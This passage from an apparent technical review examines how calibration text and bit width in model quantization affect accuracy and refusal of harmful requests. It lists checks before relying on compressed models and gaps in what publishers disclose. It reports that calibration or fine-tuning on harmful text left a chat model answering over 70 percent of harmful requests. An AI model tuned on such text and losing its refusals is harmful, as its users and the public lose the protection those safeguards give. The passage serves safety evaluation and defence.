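None of these studies isolates the effect of calibration text on refusals after weight quantization. Kadadekar compared formats and methods without varying the calibration text. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) varies the text for pruning but uses only the Pile for AWQ.

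*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared harmless and harmful calibration text for several methods, including AQLM, but each set had only ten examples, and the methods also used them for fine-tuning. With harmless text, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered rose from 0.3 percent to 18.5 percent at 4 bits. At 8 bits, where rounding errors should be far smaller, it rose almost as much, to 17.1 percent. This suggests that the fine-tuning caused most of the damage. With harmful text, the share was above 70 percent at both bit widths, which is a good reason to inspect any text used to tune a compressed model.

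The paper's AWQ figure, 42.4 percent at 4 bits, isn't comparable with these because it comes from a harsher test, on which the unquantized model already scored 29.8 percent.

Whether calibration text affects refusals is still an open question at every bit width, but there is reason to expect some effect. Calibration text changes the rounding errors, and Kaya's results show that the direction of a shift in refusals depends on those errors. To measure the effect, one would quantize the same model with the same method and bit width, using several calibration samples from each of several sources, and compare refusals within and between sources.

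### When simpler tests are enough

Many users don't need a compressed model that matches the original on every input. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the choice of calibration text barely changed average accuracy at 4 bits. At that precision, a few task tests are therefore enough for someone who wants a generally capable model and checks its answers anyway.

A model can still be useful at low bit widths. The 2-bit SignRound V2 and AQLM models in the same study still work, but they don't behave like the originals. Since the flip rate can't be smaller than the loss of accuracy, at least 11 percent of answers flipped with SignRound V2 and 5 percent with AQLM. The true figures are probably higher, because some flips will have been from wrong to right.

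### Checks before relying on a compressed model

The failures described so far suggest these checks:

- **Test the exact file, in the software that will run it.** Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B was broken, although AWQ and plain rounding worked on the same model.
- **Test on text from a source that the calibration set didn't use,** as well as on the languages and tasks that matter to the user.
- **Quantize with several calibration seeds and report the spread.** Four runs give only a rough idea of it. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured one.
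- **Compare with round-to-nearest at the same bit width and group size.** If it does as well, the calibration has achieved nothing on that test.
- **Count the tokens that reach each layer and each expert,** and compare them with the number of inputs. Record every layer where the software fell back to plain rounding.
- **Compare individual answers with the original's** if the copy is meant to replace it. Include close decisions, and use an 8-bit copy or a change of software to estimate the background rate of flips.
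- **Test refusals directly,** on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

Someone who downloads a finished model can run the tests on text, tasks and refusals, but can't vary the calibration seed or count the tokens per expert. For those two checks, the publisher has to release either the results or enough detail to repeat the quantization: the corpus, the number and length of the sequences, the seed, the group size, the damping and the software version.

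### What publishers disclose

Even research papers often leave out some of these details. Lv and colleagues omit the sample length in their sweep, and Kim and colleagues omit the bit width in theirs. Yang and colleagues list the calibration sources, the number of samples, the maximum length and the seeds, but not the group size or the damping. Lee and colleagues name the software used for each GPTQ model, but they used three different programs, so some differences between their models may come from the software.

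The number of samples a paper reports can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues requested 200 documents for their general set, but they note that the number of sequences the methods used depended on the tokenizer and the loading code. The total number of tokens would be more informative.

Disclosure is probably worse for downloadable models, though there seems to be no systematic count. Third parties often make these models with a single command, as Kaya notes, and may never look at the default calibration text. GPTQ software typically saves the bit width and group size with the weights because other programs need them to run the model. Those programs don't need the name of the calibration corpus, so it is easy to leave out. Without it, a user can't tell whether a model with good perplexity on WikiText-2 was also calibrated on WikiText-2.
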